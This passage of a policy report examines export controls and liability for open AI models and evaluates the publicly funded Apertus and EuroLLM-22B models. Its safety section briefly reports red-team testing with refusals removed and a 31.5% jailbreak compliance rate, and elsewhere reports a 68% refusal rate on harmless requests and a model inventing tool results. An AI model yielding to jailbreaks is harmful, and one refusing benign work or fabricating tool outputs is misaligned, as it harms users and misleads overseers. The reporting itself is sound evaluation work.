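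The draft is less clear about models that are very good at hacking. It would ban exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and restrict technology for finding software flaws. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can do some of this, but its developer sells it as an assistant. The ministry has not said clearly when a general model's hacking ability would bring it under the ban. If officials interpreted the ban broadly, it could stop the most dangerous open releases, which no American or European rule currently does.

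Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before sending any of the listed technologies abroad. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after this requirement began, so the interim rules have not stopped a major release. However, Beijing could later tighten the automatic licensing procedure, so a European company that relies on getting the next version of a Chinese model should have an alternative in mind.

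### What a small developer has to do

A team of three that fine-tunes an open model and uploads the result has very little to do in any of these places. More computing or a more capable model increases the demands, but not everywhere:

| What the developer does | EU | United States | China's draft export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and publishes a model below 10^23 FLOP | Normally no provider duties | Nothing under Order 14409 | Nothing, unless it uses a listed technology |
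| Fine-tunes a published model on a small dataset | Normally no provider duties | Nothing under Order 14409 | Technology that is already public is outside the controls |
| Trains and publishes a model between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP | Copyright policy and summary of the training data | Nothing compulsory | Licence needed only if it meets a condition such as size or rank |
| Publishes one of the most capable models | Full safety duties and notice to the Commission | Voluntary testing, from which open models are reportedly exempt | Automatic licence for open release, with registration in the meantime |

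The EU's rules are the most demanding, but they add only modest work for a medium-sized open model. A consortium that has kept good records of its data, as BigScience did, could use them to write the training data summary. A team that collected text carelessly would have much more trouble, and would do better to discover this before training. Public funders could help by supplying a dataset that has already been checked for copyright and comes with a draft summary.

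Responsibility for later misuse is much less settled. The European Commission states that its guidelines do not cover liability law. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, but it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an adapted model would probably be exempt, but a company that sells a medical assistant built on that model would not, so the company has good reason to run its own tests on the model.

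In the United States, Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It creates no penalty for the developer whose model they used. It is unclear whether a victim could successfully sue that developer for negligence.

Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under further guidance from China's highest court, a person harmed by generative AI that runs purely as software must show both harm and fault by the provider. According to official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, so the builder of an agent would have to take more precautions than the builder of a translation model. The standard is stricter for robots. Under a fault-based rule, the best protection for a developer that publishes its model's weights is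 probably a dated record of the tests it ran beforehand, since it will have no records of what people did with the weights.

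## What public support has produced so far

EUROPA, OMAI and several other large public programmes have yet to deliver their main models, so the best evidence of what public support achieves comes from projects that started earlier. Two of them have produced finished language models. Switzerland's Apertus came out in September 2025, and EuroLLM-22B, built by a European consortium of universities and companies, followed three months later. Both teams trained their models from scratch on public supercomputers.

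### Apertus

The Apertus team trained its first two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens of text. The text covers more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. Pre-training took about 6 million GPU-hours on Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer. That much computing would cost about £18 million at the British price of £3 per GPU-hour.

For version 1.5, the team continued training both models and taught them to interpret images and speech. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, of which the recorded pre-training runs used about 2 million. The 2 million excludes post-training, tests, trial runs and idle time on reserved processors.

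Sharing a public machine made the Apertus team's work harder. For about two weeks, the team could train only at night and at weekends because another project needed all of Alps. The team also stopped training the larger model after half the planned text, to free processors for the next version. According to Xu and colleagues, that is one reason the larger model does worse than the smaller one on several image and audio tests.

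The team uses only data that anyone can obtain, and excludes datasets whose licences forbid commercial use. If a website's owner tells crawlers (programs that copy web pages) not to copy the site, the team also removes pages copied before the owner objected. During pre-training, the program skips a random selection of tokens when it scores the model's predictions, which makes it harder for the model to memorise a text word for word.

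These rules are harder to apply to images. In one large collection, keeping only material from sites whose crawling rules the team had on file would have discarded about 96% of it. The team instead removed material from sites known to have objected, which discarded about 2%. Some other collections don't record which web page an image came from, so the team could not apply owners' objections to them.

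Version 1.5 is much better than its predecessor. The larger model's score on MATH-500, a set of school and early university problems, rose from 34% to 64%, or 74% when it reasons step by step before answering. The smaller model follows detailed instructions better than any model of similar size that the team tested. But both models still make things up. On one set of short factual questions, the larger model gave a false answer 60% of the time, up from 54% for version 1.0. After post-training, it also refused 68% of a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 3% at an earlier stage.

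### EuroLLM-22B

EuroLLM-22B covers the EU's 24 official languages and 11 others, including Arabic, Chinese, Turkish and Ukrainian. The consortium trained it on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, according to the University of Edinburgh, one of its members. The technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), credits three EuroHPC grants without giving their size. The model has 22.6 billion parameters and trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

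6 × (22.6 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 390,000 GPU-hours on H100-class processors, or £1.2 million. The consortium also won 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER for a later version that will handle speech, images and video.

The consortium compared its model with open-weight models of similar size from Google, Alibaba and the French company Mistral. AI models judged most of the answers, and a program scored the translations by comparing them with human ones. The last three rows of the table are averages over the official EU languages.

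| Test | EuroLLM-22B | Mistral 3.2 (24B) | Gemma 3 (27B) | Qwen 3 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 69.8 | 77.3 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 54.5 | 81.5 | 88.5 | 85.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 53.9 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| General knowledge in EU languages (MMMLU) | 65.6 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 79.9 |
| Translation (FLORES) | 88.9 | 86.7 | 88.8 | 86.0 |
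| Translation (WMT25) | 80.9 | 70.2 | 83.9 | 75.9 |

EuroLLM-22B is a good translator. It beats Mistral's and Alibaba's models on both translation tests, and is level with Google's on one and slightly behind on the other. It is well behind all three on everything else in the table, including general knowledge in the languages it was built for. These scores are averages, so it could still have an advantage in a small language such as Maltese.

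### Against newer models

Companies have since released stronger models. Xu and colleagues gave Apertus 1.5, EuroLLM-22B and several others the same tests, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The scores differ from those in the table above because the two teams ask and mark the questions differently.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | EuroLLM-22B | Olmo 3.1 (32B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
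| General knowledge in English | 76.5 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 43.2 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Programming | 70.3 | 51.6 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions | 87.8 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| General knowledge in many languages | 66.5 | 58.2 | 65.0 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 69.8 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Apertus beats EuroLLM-22B on all six tests, but it has three times as many parameters and took about 13 times as much computation to train. It nearly matches Qwen3.5 at following instructions but trails it by about 26 points in both mathematics and programming. Google's and Alibaba's models even answer questions about Switzerland more accurately than Apertus does.

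Xu and colleagues understate how far the smaller Apertus model trails Qwen3.5 on multilingual and cultural tests. They write that the gap, which is 13 points in English knowledge, shrinks to two or three points on these tests. Across the 12 they report, it averages about six points, and on the main test of multilingual knowledge it is 15.

Apertus has a clear lead in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. Bilingual raters scored translations from German into Sursilvan, one of its varieties, without knowing which model had produced them. The smaller Apertus model scored 77 out of 100, EuroLLM-22B scored 3.5, and a small Mistral model scored zero. The raters came from the Apertus team and its professional contacts, but bias is unlikely to explain a gap that large. EuroLLM-22B did better than Apertus at translating English into Dutch and Turkish.

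Both public models are much more open than the company models. EuroLLM's developers published the weights, the multilingual web data, the post-training data and their code. The Apertus team also published checkpoints and a list of every dataset with its licence, so version 1.5 now appears to meet every requirement of White and colleagues' top class. AIAL, an Irish research group, has checked the summary of training data that the team wrote in the EU's format. *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency, but its general information section only 48 for clarity.

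### Who uses them

People downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times in its first year, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* That averages about 330,000 downloads a month across all versions, which is high for a fully open model. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had 170,000 downloads a month in January 2026, Tan and colleagues found. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an older American open-weight model, had 6 million, about 18 times the Apertus average.

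The available 2026 figures for the leading Chinese models measure traffic. Mozilla's August count of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, for example, included seven Chinese models. These figures can't be converted into downloads, but they leave little doubt that the Chinese models have far more users than Apertus. EuroLLM-22B's technical report and launch announcement give no usage figures.

Automated programs inflate download counts, but some heavy use barely adds to them. A government office may download a model once and use it every day, and people who use a model through a website don't download it at all. Download counts also don't measure how well the model did its job.

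Named users are better evidence. The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and can't easily send them to an outside company. According to CSCS, the Basel news outlet Bajour runs the model in its own newsroom and has built a tool for searching years of cantonal parliament transcripts. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because it wanted to know exactly what data the model had learned from. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 adapted versions.

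Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip found version 1.5 more useful than the first version and more likely to indicate when it lacked information. But Apertus was still worse than commercial models at basing every part of an answer on the sources provided, the ability Liip considers most important. Liip has not used Apertus for clients.

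### From weights to a working service

Publishing the 70 billion parameters of the Apertus model does not by itself let a resident of Ticino translate a letter. The launch announcement, *Apertus*, noted that practical use would also require servers, cloud infrastructure or an interface. In the same month, the OSAI Index (2025), which records how open AI models are, listed Apertus as available on Hugging Face but with no free API for developers and no commercial provider.

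The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, aims to fill this gap by running publicly built models on computing power donated in several countries. It is the official international host of Apertus. According to Public AI, anyone can chat with the smaller version of Apertus 1.5 on its website without logging in, and developers can connect their own programs to the models. CSCS runs a separate service for Swiss academics.

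A shared service could also help the builders improve their models. Tan and colleagues, several of whom are affiliated with Public AI, note that records of how people use an open model, and where it fails, usually stay with the company that hosts it. But donors can take their computers back, so a public office that depends on the service every day would need a firmer commitment.

Hosting Apertus need not be expensive. OnPrem.ai, one of 15 organisations that tested version 1.5 before its release, compressed the larger model enough to run on a single processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. One processor costs about £26,000 a year at the British price, though a busy service would need several.

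Set-up matters as much as hardware. OnPrem.ai also found that a wrong setting made the model invent the results of software tools instead of waiting for them. Liip's tool gave the wrong population for Zurich partly because the search software had picked an outdated source. In September, Xu and colleagues timed replies of the same length from six services running the larger model, and the average times ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds. They could not compare answer quality because several services did not support the tests.

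### Whether companies already give away better models

Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at the Ticino company Artificialy, estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. His company nonetheless uses Apertus widely and likes it for translation. Liip's decision not to use it for clients illustrates the same problem. Taxpayers may reasonably ask why the government should pay for another model if a city can download a better one from Google or Alibaba for free.

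Tan and colleagues reply that companies can stop releasing open-weight models. They cite reports that Llama 4 will be Meta's last open-weight Llama, and note that Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code service in April 2026. The Llama example is stronger, because users can keep running the weights they have downloaded but depend on the company for the next version. But other companies have so far kept releasing strong open-weight models, and the best of these are now only months behind the closed ones.

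Publicly funded developers also rely on the weights that companies publish. EuroLLM's developers used Qwen and Gemma models to write mathematics exercises for pre-training, and several companies' models to write answers for post-training. If companies stopped publishing weights, the next public model would be harder to build. This supports Tan and colleagues' warning, but it also means EuroLLM is less independent than its supporters suggest.

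The objection is strongest for ordinary work in widely spoken languages. Even at translating between the EU's official languages, Google's Gemma 3 was about as good as EuroLLM-22B. The objection is weaker where companies have supplied nothing comparable, as with Romansh translation, and where researchers need to see the training data. EPFL used Apertus as one basis for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical models, which it could not have done with a model whose training data was unavailable.

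### Whether the sums are too small

Another criticism based on Magnolfi's estimate is that catching up would take more training runs, computing power and investment, while the best models improve every few months. Tan and colleagues, who favour public spending, partly agree. They say Finland, Sweden, Norway, Italy and others each used public computing time to build models for their own languages, which divided Europe's resources and left no project with enough to reach the frontier.

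Public computing time is still being split between similar projects. EuroLLM-22B and OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B both cover the official EU languages and were trained on EuroHPC supercomputers, each using about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training. With both allocations, one team could have trained a 22-billion-parameter model on twice as much text as EuroLLM-22B.

But more computing alone would not close the gap. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took less than a sixth of the computation used for the larger Apertus model, yet Olmo 3's successor, Olmo 3.1, is much better than Apertus at mathematics and programming. Olmo is trained mainly on English, while Apertus is trained on many more languages and under stricter data rules. Part of the difference therefore comes from the Swiss team's goals, and a larger grant would not remove it.

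Modest support can also produce widely used models other than chatbots. LAION, a non-profit, used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy to train models that connect text with images or sound. Its sound model, CLAP, had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter version. Tan and colleagues, one of whom belongs to LAION, also say that some of these community-built models matched or beat similar ones from closed companies at release. Other developers build such models into their own products, where even a small one can be useful for years.

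### Whether public money spreads dangerous ability

Stinckwich and colleagues studied when an AI system deserves recognition as a "digital public good". In a foreword to the study, Stephanie Hung and Antonio Zaballos of the Asian Development Bank warn that requiring developers to publish everything, including weights and training data, may make misuse easier and work against the public interest. They do not object to openness on principle, since their bank paid for the study and supports open technology.

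Apertus has probably added very little danger. On a test of hazardous knowledge, the larger Apertus 1.5 model scored 57%, the same as Meta's Llama 3.3, which had been available since December 2024. Training the Apertus model took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

Before release, the team removed the refusals from copies of the models and tested how much those copies would help with weapons, child sexual abuse and other serious harms. It also gave the copies to outside testers. A single severe and likely risk could have stopped the release. The team keeps the detailed criteria private because they could help attackers, but provides its report on request.

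The smaller Apertus model complied with 31.5% of harmful requests when testers used known tricks to get past its refusals. Xu and colleagues admit that the main protection against misuse is the models' limited ability rather than their training to refuse. If version 2.0, planned for 2027, catches up with the best open-weight models, it will lose that protection, and the team's tests before release will matter far more.

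Tan and colleagues argue that public institutions should take on the long-term safety work, and Apertus is a small example. People must now accept a use policy before downloading the models. This gives the team a way to send updates to organisations that run them, so honest users may hear about a fault sooner.

### What would have happened anyway

No study appears to have estimated what open AI would look like without public support. Ticino could probably have run one of Google's or Alibaba's open-weight models on its own computers, so the canton might have had a private translation service anyway. It seems less likely that a company would have spent money on Romansh, which has few speakers. BLOOM might never have existed without French supercomputer time, but its contributors might have put their effort into another project.

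When Stinckwich and colleagues did their study, no AI system had qualified under the international standard for digital public goods. They recommend that public computing programmes pay for running models as well as building them, and that funders make renewal depend on regular reports of what a system has achieved. These reports would show who uses a model, but not what those people would have used without it.

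Britain could better measure what public support produces by using the lottery in UKRI's open access call. Because the lottery chooses winners by chance alone, UKRI could follow winners and losers for a few years and count the models and datasets each group produced and the users it attracted.
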